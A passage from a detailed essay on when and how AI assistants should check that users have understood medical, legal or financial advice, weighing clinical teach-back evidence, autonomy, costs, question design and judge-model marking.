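But the argument from autonomy is also much weaker when the check is only offered. Cordell might well have declined one for the same reason she did not ask questions. Others will decline because they believe they have understood, a belief held by most of the emergency patients with deficits whom Engel and colleagues interviewed. The user is free to choose, but her choice depends on her own poor sense of how well she has understood, which is the problem the check was meant to address.

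The assistant can reduce this problem without removing the choice by changing how it words the offer. Asking whether the user would like to be checked makes her admit that she might need it. The assistant can instead ask one specific question and let her ignore it. This will probably catch more mistakes, since answering is easier than volunteering for a test, but it is slightly pushier because she has to decide not to answer.

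Whether a required check is coercive depends on what the adviser holds back. In the Veterans Affairs trial, it was the signature and therefore the operation. This is defensible because operating on someone who does not know what she has agreed to would wrong her. An assistant cannot sensibly hold back its advice, because the user needs the advice before she can restate it. It can only refuse to continue, which could harm someone with an urgent follow-up question more than the misunderstanding would. Refusing may also protect her very little, since she can usually ask another assistant or use a search engine. A pause before the assistant carries out an irreversible instruction is easier to justify, because she may not have meant to authorize the action.

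Residents in the telehealth pilot were similarly divided over whether teach-back should be mandatory. Those in favour argued that education "empowers patients". Those against thought teach-back was effective in the right situations, and pointed out that the time it takes depends on the patient's engagement and education. Both groups have a point, but the empowerment argument supports offering teach-back more clearly than requiring it.

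### Unequal burdens

The studies of time and satisfaction leave out many of the people who would find a check hardest. The Delft researchers excluded patients who spoke too little Dutch and those with dementia, delirium, intoxication or a psychiatric disorder that impaired their thinking. Gorlick and colleagues found too little research on emergency discharge among patients with limited English. Ninety-four of the 100 participants in Kemp's study were white. The figure of 99 seconds is therefore probably too low for some of the people who would use an AI assistant.

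A restatement tests expression as well as understanding. Someone may understand instructions in her second language but be unable to write them out in it, especially under pressure. If the check is required, she may fail it because of her grammar. Clinicians often need a trained interpreter for such patients, but an assistant that works in several languages can let her answer in her first language. This removes much of the burden if the assistant judges answers in that language as well as it judges answers in English.

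Disability can make a check much more burdensome than these averages suggest. Someone who types five words a minute with an eye-tracker would need nearly eight minutes for the 38-word restatement. People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may understand much more than they can put into words, so a check that requires everyone to answer in free text counts their difficulty in producing words as evidence of confusion. Choosing between pictures or tapping once could be a fairer check for them.

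Checks are harder to design for people in distress, because distress makes a check both more useful and more burdensome. Seely and colleagues note that patients in an emergency may be less able to take in information or communicate, and that urgency can outweigh the need for consent. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets needs a short instruction at once. Asking her to restate it could reveal that she has misheard the number to call, but it could also delay the call. Someone writing about suicidal thoughts who is asked to explain the advice back might feel that the assistant was processing them rather than listening. In such cases a required check is very hard to defend, and even an optional one should wait until the user has done what is urgent.

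### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about autonomy

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A well-made check would do that by helping the user understand the advice before she acts on it.

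The same document contains a warning against going too far, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. It may raise these points, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email.

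This is close to the distinction between checking whether the woman understands the risk of stopping her antibiotic and pressing her to keep taking it. The passage is about intentions, though, and a user can be clear about what she wants and still be wrong about the dose. The passage is therefore some reason for a model to check her understanding, but a better reason to accept her answer when she understands and disagrees.

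The Spec also seems to favour offered checks over required ones. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. If checking were a default of this kind, the pharmacist could turn it off, and a hospital could turn it on for discharge advice. OpenAI's earlier *our approach to the model spec* says that the company values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". It says this to explain why models should not choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, so it bears only indirectly on whether a model may ask someone to restate a dose.

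Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. If that description is right, a developer following Anthropic's approach would rely less on a rule about when to check and more on the model's judgement of whether a question would be considerate or condescending. That could spare the pharmacist and the frightened parent a check, but users would find it harder to predict when the model will check their understanding. Models also do not always behave as their developers intend, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

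## When an AI assistant should check understanding

Checks take users' time and try their patience, so an AI assistant needs a way to choose when to ask. The clinical evidence is a starting point, but an assistant's position differs from a nurse's in some ways that make a check more useful and in others that make it less so.

### How an assistant differs from a clinic

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, note that people talking face to face can use non-verbal cues to judge how much the other person has understood, and that experts have had to adapt as these conversations move to text. An assistant that cannot see the user's face has more reason to ask what they have understood. It also doesn't tire of asking, so only the user's patience limits how much it can check.

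The advice also stays on the screen, so a user who can follow it has less need of a check to help her remember it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, found that all four chatbots' answers about a hormone disorder were harder to read than the American sixth-grade level (about age eleven). Users may not notice the difficulty. In *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care*, 87.9 per cent of participants agreed that they had understood a chatbot's information well, although readability measures rated it as difficult. Neither a readability score nor a patient's own rating measures comprehension, so these participants may have been right.

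An AI assistant has no close equivalent to a nurse's professional duty of care. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional AI Advice* that general-purpose AI models face neither the pre-market review nor the professional oversight that governs medical practice. A California law signed in October 2025 prohibits AI companies from implying that their systems provide care from a licensed professional.

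For the user, having no second person to catch a misunderstanding may matter more than the legal difference. A patient who leaves hospital with the wrong idea about her capsules may still talk to a pharmacist or see her own doctor the following week, but people who ask an assistant often see nobody. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a release from the American health policy organization KFF, reports that 32 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. According to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*, about 42 per cent of those who had asked AI about their physical health never followed up with a professional. Many of them probably had minor complaints, but no clinician had a chance to notice if any of them had misunderstood the answer.

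### When the advice itself is wrong

A check shows whether the user has understood the advice, not whether the advice is right. If an assistant gives the wrong dose, a user can restate it accurately, pass the check, and still take the wrong dose.

It is hard to say how often this would happen, because error rates vary with the model, the subject and the test. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 2026 comparison of six chatbots on cases of chronic cough. The chatbots were about 80 per cent accurate on average but overlooked significant clinical information in every case. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews studies of how well people and programs judge whether and where to seek care. The language models, which are now old, were right 57.8 to 76.0 per cent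 of the time, and laypeople were right 47.3 to 62.4 per cent of the time.

Artificial test conditions can also exaggerate the problem. One widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined that study's exam-style format, which required a lettered answer and forbade clarifying questions. More natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and requiring a lettered answer was a strong cause of failure in some cases.

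Advice can also be slanted without being false. Chen, Li and colleagues ran a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese public hospital, randomly offering some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' concern about legal liability.

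The offer lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share including a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of patients took up the offer, so the effect on those who did was roughly five times as large. Some of the prescriptions it prevented may have been unnecessary, and the researchers do not say whether patients were better off. But a patient who had understood the chatbot's warnings about antibiotics would pass a check on them, and checking would only have made the chatbot's slant more effective.

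An assistant may also give poor advice because it has misunderstood the user. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for health assistants that deal directly with patients, found that their main weakness in judging urgency was recommending a level of care before asking enough questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on safety and workflow but passed only 36 per cent of these tests.

An assistant may therefore do more good by questioning the user before it answers than after. Users seem willing to spend the time. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people try two assistants on their own health questions, and the participants rated the one designed to ask about their circumstances as more helpful and relevant. Participants in the accompanying interviews valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. Asking users to restate the answer can still reveal a fact the assistant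 lacked, for instance if the woman with the skin infection says she will take the capsule along with her blood thinner. But asking her beforehand what else she takes is a more reliable way to find this out.

Warnings are another remedy for wrong advice. But *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) observes that people asking about their health may not know enough to verify an answer, so their real decision is whether to ask an AI model at all. Checking that they have understood the answer does not help with that decision.

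### What people do with AI advice

Misunderstandings matter more because many people act on an assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

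Users were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People reported following even the high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time. They were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

These figures are self-reported, and 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so some participants may have said yes to be agreeable when they had not followed it. Few of the conversations concerned anything like a drug dose. Still, the study does not support the hope that users will hold back or seek a second opinion when a mistake would do the most harm.

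For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 real patients in China to keep diaries for four weeks. Of 587 entries recording a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. One woman with an inflamed ear went to hospital for an examination after two chatbots told her to. Another asked about her recovery every day after an operation. The participants were mostly young graduates, and the researchers paid them for each entry, so the counts are weak evidence about patients in general. But the diaries show people using an assistant for decisions that a discharge nurse would want to check, such as whether to go back to the doctor.

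In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people used self-triage tools to gather and analyse information, but put it together and made the final decision themselves. An assistant that only asks users to repeat its advice may therefore miss a mistake, because a user can report the advice accurately and still combine it wrongly with something her sister told her.

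None of these studies measured how often users misunderstood correct advice, and this gap is typical. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies and found that most of the evidence came from ratings of chatbots' answers or from people's own reports, with little on high-stakes or long-term use. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, 131 adults used an assistant to help them interpret test results. The researchers measured whether the adults found it usable, would use it again and would recommend it, but did not test whether it improved their comprehension.

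### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation can at least organize the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the user has misunderstood something consequential, *r* the share of such misunderstandings that a check repairs, *L* the average loss from one that goes unrepaired, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, plus *c*. The check is worth making when

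*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, and the user's time is the easiest one to work with.

Mahajan and colleagues report figures from Delft in which teach-back cut the share of patients with a deficit by 76 per cent at discharge and by 36 per cent after two to four days, so *r* is roughly 0.76 or 0.36. Neither is a randomized estimate. The 0.76 figure suits advice that the user will act on at once, and 0.36 suits advice she has to remember. An assistant's advice stays on the screen, so the right value might lie between the two, but the assistant may also be worse than a nurse at spotting a wrong answer. In the Veterans Affairs trial, repeat back reduced wrong answers on the questionnaire by only about a tenth, which would make *r* 0.10, though that was a different kind of test.

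Suppose a check takes 100 seconds, about the average in Delft, and *r* is 0.36. A father asks how to measure and space doses of his daughter's liquid medicine, and there is a 30 per cent chance that he has misunderstood the answer. The check is worthwhile if the average time lost to a misunderstanding exceeds 100 ÷ (0.30 × 0.36), which is 926 seconds or about 15 minutes. Most dosing errors do no harm, but if one in twenty led to a six-hour hospital visit, the average loss would be 18 minutes, and the check would be just worth making.

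Suppose a woman asks whether she can take a vitamin tablet with breakfast, and the assistant says yes. If the chance of a consequential misunderstanding is 2 per cent, the average loss from one has to exceed 3.9 hours for a check to be worthwhile. A loss that large is hard to imagine for a vitamin tablet, but easy to imagine for an equally short answer about two drugs that she must never take together. A low chance of misunderstanding is therefore a good reason to skip the check only when the stakes are also low.

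The break-even loss depends heavily on how well the check works:

| Share of misunderstandings repaired | Break-even loss if 30% misunderstand | Break-even loss if 2% misunderstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (Delft, at discharge) | 7 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 0.36 (Delft, after 2–4 days) | 15 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 0.10 (Veterans Affairs) | 56 minutes | 13.9 hours |

It depends just as heavily on how long the check takes. A narrow question that takes 15 seconds would lower the figures in the middle row to about 2 and 35 minutes, if it caught as many important mistakes as a longer check. Making checks shorter may be easier than making them more effective.

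### What the rule leaves out

The calculation assumes that the advice is right. Suppose instead that it is right nine times in ten, and that misunderstanding wrong advice always spares the user its harm. If following wrong advice does as much harm as misunderstanding right advice, correcting ten misunderstandings helps nine users and hurts one, so the benefit of checking falls by a fifth. This is close to a worst case, because misunderstanding wrong advice rarely prevents the harm. But an assistant that is unsure of its answer should say so, or refer the user to someone who knows, before it checks that she has understood the details.

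The rule also treats each check separately, but users tire of repeated questions, so an unnecessary check makes later ones less effective. The assistant should therefore interrupt only when the benefit is well above 100 seconds.

Measuring losses in the user's own time is awkward when the harm falls on someone else, such as a child, or could be fatal. Converting a small risk of death into hours at a fixed rate would need further justification. The rule also leaves out a user's wish not to be questioned, which is a reason to make most checks optional.

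The rule counts only misunderstandings, so it leaves out another benefit of checking. A restatement sometimes uncovers a practical obstacle, like the school that would not give a lunchtime dose.

The rule's largest weakness is that nobody knows *p* for most of the advice assistants give, and users can't estimate it reliably. The rule is most useful for deciding the easy cases at either end and for identifying what a developer would need to measure.

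### When to check

An assistant can't realistically work out probabilities for each answer, but it can recognize the kinds of advice that users are likely to misunderstand or that would lead to a large loss if misunderstood.

The case for checking understanding is clearest when an act is irreversible, because the user can't undo a mistake she notices later. A check that takes 100 seconds is worthwhile before someone deletes the only copy of her files or gives up a pension guarantee.

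People are fairly likely to get medicine doses wrong, and a mistake can do serious harm. In the 2020 trial of dosing lessons, a quarter of parents measured their child's medicine wrongly even after a demonstration. Deadlines carry a similar risk, because people can remember the number of days but count from the wrong one. A tenant who has 14 days from the date on a letter to object may count from the day she opens it, and lose her case because she objects two days late.

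An assistant should check that users have understood warning signs, even though most users will never need them. In the earlier illustration, half of 1,000 patients with skin infections were unsure when to return, and ten of those 500 (2 per cent) came back dangerously late. If a late return meant three extra days in hospital, the average loss would be about 86 minutes per misunderstanding. With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.4, that is about ten times the break-even point of 8 minutes, so the check is worth making.

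Counter-intuitive advice is easy to misremember as something more familiar. Someone with asthma may need to use a preventive inhaler every day, even when she feels well, but it seems natural to save medicine for bad days. Luettgau and colleagues found that people tend to follow surprising advice, which is another reason to make sure they have understood it correctly.

The best trigger for a check is a user's own misstatement of the advice. If the woman with the skin infection writes, "Great, so one with each meal", the assistant already knows she has misunderstood and doesn't need to ask a question first. It should correct the spacing of the doses and then check that she has understood the correction. A user who describes the plan correctly without prompting has already shown that they understand it, and a further question would be a nuisance.

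### When not to check

In an emergency, an AI assistant should wait to check understanding until the user has done what is urgent. Asking sooner could cause harm by delaying the user, and an instruction to call an ambulance is so short that few people will misunderstand it.

An assistant does not need to check understanding when a misunderstanding would do little harm. Someone who misreads a recipe, for example, might spoil a meal. Most questions people ask an assistant are probably closer to the recipe than to a drug dose, so a well-designed assistant would check understanding after only a small minority of its answers.

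Expertise makes misunderstanding less likely, but an assistant should judge it by what the user has shown, not only by what she claims. If a nurse gives the patient's weight, the drug's concentration and her own calculation, that is already better evidence of understanding than a restatement would be. Just writing "I'm a nurse" is weaker evidence. Expertise in one subject also does not carry over to another, so the nurse may need as much help as anyone else with a tax deadline.

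### Checking by literacy or by stakes

An assistant could instead aim its checks at people with limited health literacy, who misunderstand more often. In a similar effort at one public hospital, researchers screened patients with diabetes for limited health literacy and randomly assigned 63 primary care doctors to be told, or not, which of their patients had it. The trial covered 182 patients with limited health literacy.

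The doctors who were told had about three times the odds of using recommended techniques for these patients. But they were less satisfied with their visits (81 per cent against 93 per cent), and their patients were no more confident about managing their diabetes (average scores of 12.6 and 12.9). Because these scores measured confidence rather than comprehension, the patients may have understood more than the scores suggest. Still, the researchers concluded that screening was unlikely to do much for patients' health without training and support for the doctors. Similarly, labelling some users as poor readers would probably do little for them unless the assistant also had a good way of helping them.

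It is also difficult to identify the people who need checking. Morris, MacLean and colleagues (2006), in *The Single Item Literacy Screener*, tested a one-question screen on 999 adults with diabetes, 169 of whom had limited reading ability. It identified 54 per cent of the 169, missing about 78, and correctly passed 83 per cent of the others, wrongly flagging about 141. An assistant that guessed from a user's spelling might easily do worse, and would insult people.

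The harm a misunderstanding could cause is a better guide to when an assistant should check than the user's literacy, even if a screen could identify limited literacy perfectly. In the 2006 label study, patients with limited literacy were only about 1.7 times as likely as those with adequate literacy to misread at least one label. If the two groups' error rates were the chance of a consequential misunderstanding, a 100-second check would break even when a misunderstanding would lose about 7 minutes for the first group and 12 minutes for the second. Losses vary far more than that, from a spoiled omelette to weeks in hospital. A developer who has to choose between the two guides should therefore decide whether to check by what could go wrong, and use signs of limited literacy mainly to decide how to explain.

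### Writing more plainly

The assistant may be able to prevent the misunderstanding by using plain wording, which takes the user no extra time and may save her some.

There is encouraging evidence that language models can help. In a study summarized by the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rewrite hospital discharge notes in plain language. Each participant read two original and two rewritten notes, covering four common illnesses, and answered four multiple-choice questions. Scores were 1.2 points higher for the rewritten notes. If each question was worth one point, that is a gain of 30 percentage points, far more than repeat back achieved in the Veterans Affairs trial. The gain was larger among Black and Hispanic participants and those who reported less health knowledge.

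Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study. Those who dropped out were more likely to be Black or to lack a bachelor's degree, so the result may not hold for some of the readers who most need plain language. The notes were also standard examples, which people may read less carefully than an account of their own illness.

A 2026 trial in Croatia found no such gain when it randomly gave 133 people with breast cancer either ChatGPT's summaries of medical research or the existing plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Comprehension did not differ overall, and a further analysis suggested that the two kinds of summary were equivalent. The results are compatible because rewriting helps most when the original is hard for patients to understand. Kumar's model started from notes that doctors write for other doctors, whereas the comparison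 text in Croatia was already meant for patients.

Plain writing should therefore come before any check, as the cataract trial also suggested. It also makes checking less worthwhile. If clearer wording halved the father's chance of misunderstanding the medicine instructions, from 30 to 15 per cent, the break-even loss would double to about 31 minutes. The check would no longer be worthwhile in the example above, but it still would be if a wrong dose were more dangerous. Clear wording also can't show which users have misunderstood. In the 2006 study, one patient in ten misread even the clearer label.

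### Comprehension rules in finance

People also take legal and financial questions to assistants. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, from the British consumer organization Which?, reports a survey in which about one in six people always or often relied on AI for financial advice and just over one in ten for legal advice. Which? also tested six AI tools on 40 questions about subjects such as money, law and health, and found inaccurate and risky answers.

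Financial regulation offers a model for requiring attention to understanding without testing every customer. *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires firms to communicate in ways that customers are likely to understand and, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them. Most of these rules date from July 2023. In deciding whether to test, a firm should consider how important the customer's decision is, how much harm a misunderstanding could do, how vulnerable the customers are and whether the message is too urgent to wait. These factors are close to those in the rule above, including its exception for emergencies.

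The FCA is less demanding about individual conversations. Where appropriate, a firm talking to one customer must "ask the retail customer whether they understand the information" and whether they have further questions. Patients often mistakenly answer yes when asked whether they understand. The rule covers any "interactive dialogue", so it plausibly applies to a bank's chatbot, which could comply by asking a question that reveals very little about the customer's understanding. A general-purpose assistant answering the same customer query would probably fall outside the duty, which applies only to certain firms.

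The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review of current practice, describes a small firm that phoned customers after a sale to check that they knew their monthly payments, the length of the agreement and what to do if they fell behind. Another firm tested its product communications on vulnerable customers and rewrote them until those customers could correctly recall at least 80 per cent of the key points. Others asked customers to explain the main message of an advertisement in their own words. The FCA criticizes firms that took sales figures or a lack of complaints as evidence of understanding. It does not report whether the better practices saved customers money, so they are examples to copy with some caution.

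Developers of AI assistants could test explanations on a few hundred volunteers, find out which ones people misread, and improve the wording for every later user without asking those users anything. This suits an assistant less well than a bank, because a bank sends the same letter to thousands of people while an assistant writes a new answer for each user. A developer could test how the assistant usually explains an antibiotic or a pension transfer, but not the exact sentence that will confuse a particular user. For advice with a lot at stake, the assistant would still have to ask the user what she has understood.

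## How an assistant can ask the question and judge the answer

AI assistants rarely check users' understanding unless someone designs them to. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* tested several chatbots on common cancer operations and found a single attempt, in which ChatGPT offered to help the user understand a pathology result but didn't test whether they understood it. A developer who wants an assistant to check understanding has to choose a question and find a reliable way to mark the answer.

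### Four ways to ask

An assistant can ask the user to restate the advice, to pick an answer from a list, to apply the advice to a new situation (an application question), or to say what they plan to do. The table shows how each might work for the woman with the skin infection.

| Form | Example | What it reveals best | How she could pass without understanding | What it asks of her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
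| Free restatement | "How would you explain this treatment to your husband?" | Missing points and unexpected mistakes | Copying the assistant's answer | A few sentences |
| Multiple choice | "When will you take the second capsule?", with four times | Mistakes the developer expected | Guessing | One tap |
| Application question | "It is 9 p.m. and you missed the afternoon capsule. What will you do?" | Whether she can use the advice | A lucky guess from general knowledge | A sentence and some thought |
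| Plan | "What times will you take them tomorrow?" | Clashes with her day or her other medicines | Staying vague | A phrase or two |

Copying is a bigger problem for an assistant than for a nurse, because the user can still see the advice on the screen. An assistant could detect a pasted sentence, but not reliably one with a few words changed. Hiding the advice would turn the check into a memory test. An easier option is to ask a question that the advice does not answer word for word.

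*PaniniQA* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that questions people about their hospital discharge instructions. To ask about a detail such as how often to take a drug, the system blanks out the detail and has a language model turn the sentence into an ordinary question, so that people cannot simply match the text. This is only a modest obstacle, since the answer to "How often should you take it?" is still on the screen. "What time will you take the second capsule?" would be harder to answer by copying, because the screen doesn't show that time.

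A program can mark multiple-choice answers without a language model, so there are no marking errors. Multiple choice also suits people who find writing hard. But someone who guesses will pass a four-option question one time in four, and the developer has to anticipate the likely mistakes. A list of clock times that included noon would have revealed the woman's mistake about spacing, but a choice between two, three and four capsules a day would not.

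An application question is fair only if the answer follows from the advice. If the assistant never said what to do about a missed capsule, a wrong answer reveals a gap in the advice, and the assistant should fill that gap without telling the user she misunderstood. When Cai and colleagues let GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write questions freely, it often asked about things the instructions did not cover, and testers rated its questions as less appropriate. But the physicians they consulted liked one of these questions, which asked how to look after a stent (a tube holding an airway open), because a patient would need to know this.

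A question about the user's plan can reveal mistakes that a question about one instruction would miss. In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a doctor recalls telling a man who took glipizide for diabetes to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later his blood sugar was still high, because he had thought metformin replaced glipizide. He could have correctly explained how to take metformin, but asking him "Which diabetes medicines will you take tomorrow?" would probably have exposed the mistake.

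For most advice worth checking, a question about the user's plan seems the best place to start, because it is short and its answer is hard to copy. It does not cover warning signs, because they are not part of a plan for tomorrow. For those, the assistant can ask an application question, such as what the woman would do if she began shivering on Saturday night but the redness had not moved.

### Systems that have questioned people

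Software was checking patients' understanding well before modern language models. *Taking the Time to Care* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack, 2009) describes an animated nurse that explained a discharge booklet to patients in their hospital beds and gave them short, open-book multiple-choice tests. In the first version, one mistake about medicines made the program repeat the whole section, which typically took 19 minutes, and most testers were visibly upset. The revised version showed patients where to find the answer in the booklet and alerted a human nurse if they failed again.

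Nineteen hospital patients tried the revised version, in sessions averaging 40 minutes. All finished, and 74 per cent said they would rather get their discharge instructions this way than from a doctor or nurse. The program left an average of 2.4 unresolved issues per patient for a human nurse to follow up. The paper reports what patients thought of the system but not how much they understood.

A second study gives a reason to want both. In *Using Computer Agents to Explain Medical Documents to Patients*, Bickmore, Pfeifer and Paasche-Orlow randomly assigned 29 people to read a research consent form alone or to have it explained by a person or a similar animated character. The participants then took a test with the form in front of them.

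People who used the character averaged 42 per cent on the test, those taught by a person 39 per cent, and those who read alone 26 per cent. The 13 people with limited health literacy averaged 27 per cent, with no significant difference between the three methods. Yet people who used the character rated their willingness to sign at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 2.8 for those taught by a person. The groups were far too small to give precise figures, but a pleasant explanation can evidently make people keen to agree to something they have not understood.

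One participant said she would ask a computer to repeat something five times but a person only once, because she would not want to seem stupid. This supports the idea that some people are more candid with software.

Cai and colleagues measured what people learned from PaniniQA. Thirty graduates with no medical training each read five sets of invented discharge instructions, one under each of five conditions, and then filled in blanks from memory. In one condition they only read the instructions, and they did worse than when the chatbot also questioned them. The table gives results for the other four conditions.

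| Who wrote the questions | Did the chatbot respond to answers? | Blanks filled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical student | No | 80.6% |
| Medical student | Yes | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5, guided by key facts that another program had extracted | Yes | 88.3% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | Yes | 74.1% |

Feedback raised scores by 12 points when the questions were the same. But good questions without feedback led to higher scores than poor questions with it, so developers should work on the questions as well as the marking. The study's design somewhat favoured the medical student's questions, because there were more of them (7.5 per set of instructions, compared with about six) and a medical student also chose the blanks. The testers were also well educated and were reading about someone else's illness.

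*EHRTutor* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes a more conversational approach, using GPT-4. It discards any question that the discharge instructions cannot answer, gives a hint when the patient is wrong, and ends with a summary that includes the points the patient did not grasp. A filter this strict could also discard good application questions, since instructions don't specify what to do at 9 p.m. on a particular day. A better filter would keep questions whose answers follow from the advice.

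Zhang and colleagues tested the system only on a simulated patient, a language model that gave right, wrong or irrelevant answers at random. Two medical students rated the conversations highly. This is some evidence that the system can hold a sensible conversation, but it doesn't show that patients learn from it. Later work includes *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), in which people took a comprehension test after a human or a chatbot taught them, and *DischargeSim* (2025), which used multiple-choice tests in simulated discharge conversations.

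In *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 180 patients at a hospital in Lanzhou, China, to learn about their condition from staff, from a recording in a synthetic copy of their doctor's voice, or from one in a copy of their own voice. Patients then recited what they had learned, and ChatGPT scored the share of key points they got right. The average was 73 per cent for patients taught by staff, 87 per cent for those who heard their doctor's voice and 93 per cent for those who heard their own.

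The trial shows that a hospital can collect spoken restatements and have a language model mark them. It does not show that checking improved anyone's understanding, because it tested the recordings and used ChatGPT's scores only to measure the result. Its figures call for some caution, because the paper's captions describe all the patients as having lung cancer, while its table lists heart disease as the most common diagnosis.

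*Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a scoping review, describes tools that lead patients through the consent process, simplify the forms or answer patients' questions. Chatbots for informed consent have mostly been used in these ways, rather than to check what patients have understood.

### Checking at a distance

Teach-back by telephone is perhaps the closest human equivalent to a check by an assistant, since the nurse cannot see the patient either. *Patient Education and Counseling Teach-Back Techniques in Telehealth* (2026), a review of ten studies, found that teach-back was consistently associated with better knowledge, confidence and self-management. It rated the evidence moderate in quality, with many small samples and short follow-ups.

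The Australian helpline study, *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, is less encouraging. Teach-back had no effect on its main outcome, whether callers felt they had enough information. When nurses used teach-back, however, they had about two and a half times the odds of giving callers the top rating for understanding. The study did not test the callers, so we don't know whether those ratings were accurate.

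The helpline's researchers judged teach-back unsuitable for calls under four minutes and told nurses it was inappropriate when a caller only wanted to confirm a decision she had already made. Many exchanges with an assistant are at least as short, which is another reason to prefer one narrow question to a full restatement.

An assistant that waits a few days to check will lose many users. *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care* describes a study in which automated calls asked 6,867 patients to answer five questions on the phone's keypad, and only 44 per cent answered all five. In another study, 87 per cent of 7,246 patients replied to at least one text message, so a single short question may do better. A second check later is still useful when the user has to remember the advice for weeks, but the first should come during the conversation.

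### Marking a restatement

A judge model (here, a language model that scores the user's restatement) needs a list of points to check the restatement against. The assistant should write this list before it asks the question, and base it on what the user needs to know rather than on its earlier answer, which may have left something out. The judge then marks each point as present, missing or contradicted.

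Suppose the woman types: "One at half past nine, half past four and half past eleven, for a week. If the redness goes past the line I'll mention it at my appointment on Friday."

| Point | Her words | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| One capsule three times a day, spread out | "half past nine, half past four and half past eleven" | Present |
| Seven days | "for a week" | Present |
| Return the same day if the redness crosses the line | "I'll mention it at my appointment on Friday" | Contradicted |
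| Return the same day if feverish or shivering | None | Missing |

She may have left out fever and shivering only because she was being brief, so the assistant can ask what else would bring her back. But her plan to wait until Friday could leave her at home with a spreading infection, so the assistant should correct it at once, even if the check was optional and she got everything else right.

A total score, such as the share of key points that Sun and colleagues used, hides this difference.

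Users also say things that are not on the list. The woman might add that she will stop her blood thinner for the week, which contradicts none of the four points but may be dangerous. Or she might sensibly add that she will also come back if she starts vomiting. Zhang and colleagues warn that their system could mark a symptom as wrong just because the discharge instructions did not mention it.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to handle such additions. In its tests, language models explain discharge plans to simulated patients, and a judge model assesses each medical claim the explaining model makes. The judge checks whether the hospital's note supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it, and quotes the relevant words. It separately rates the claim as appropriate, questionable or harmful. An assistant could check its user's statements in the same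 two ways.

### How well language models mark

Before their trial, Sun and colleagues compared ChatGPT's marks with those agreed by three senior nurses, using recitations by 30 volunteers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 when ChatGPT compared an automatic transcript with the standard text word for word, and 0.87 when it worked from the audio and judged meaning. Because both the input and the marking method changed, the figures do not show how much the transcription errors reduced agreement. Recitations of a standard text are also easier to mark than a user's account of her own plans.

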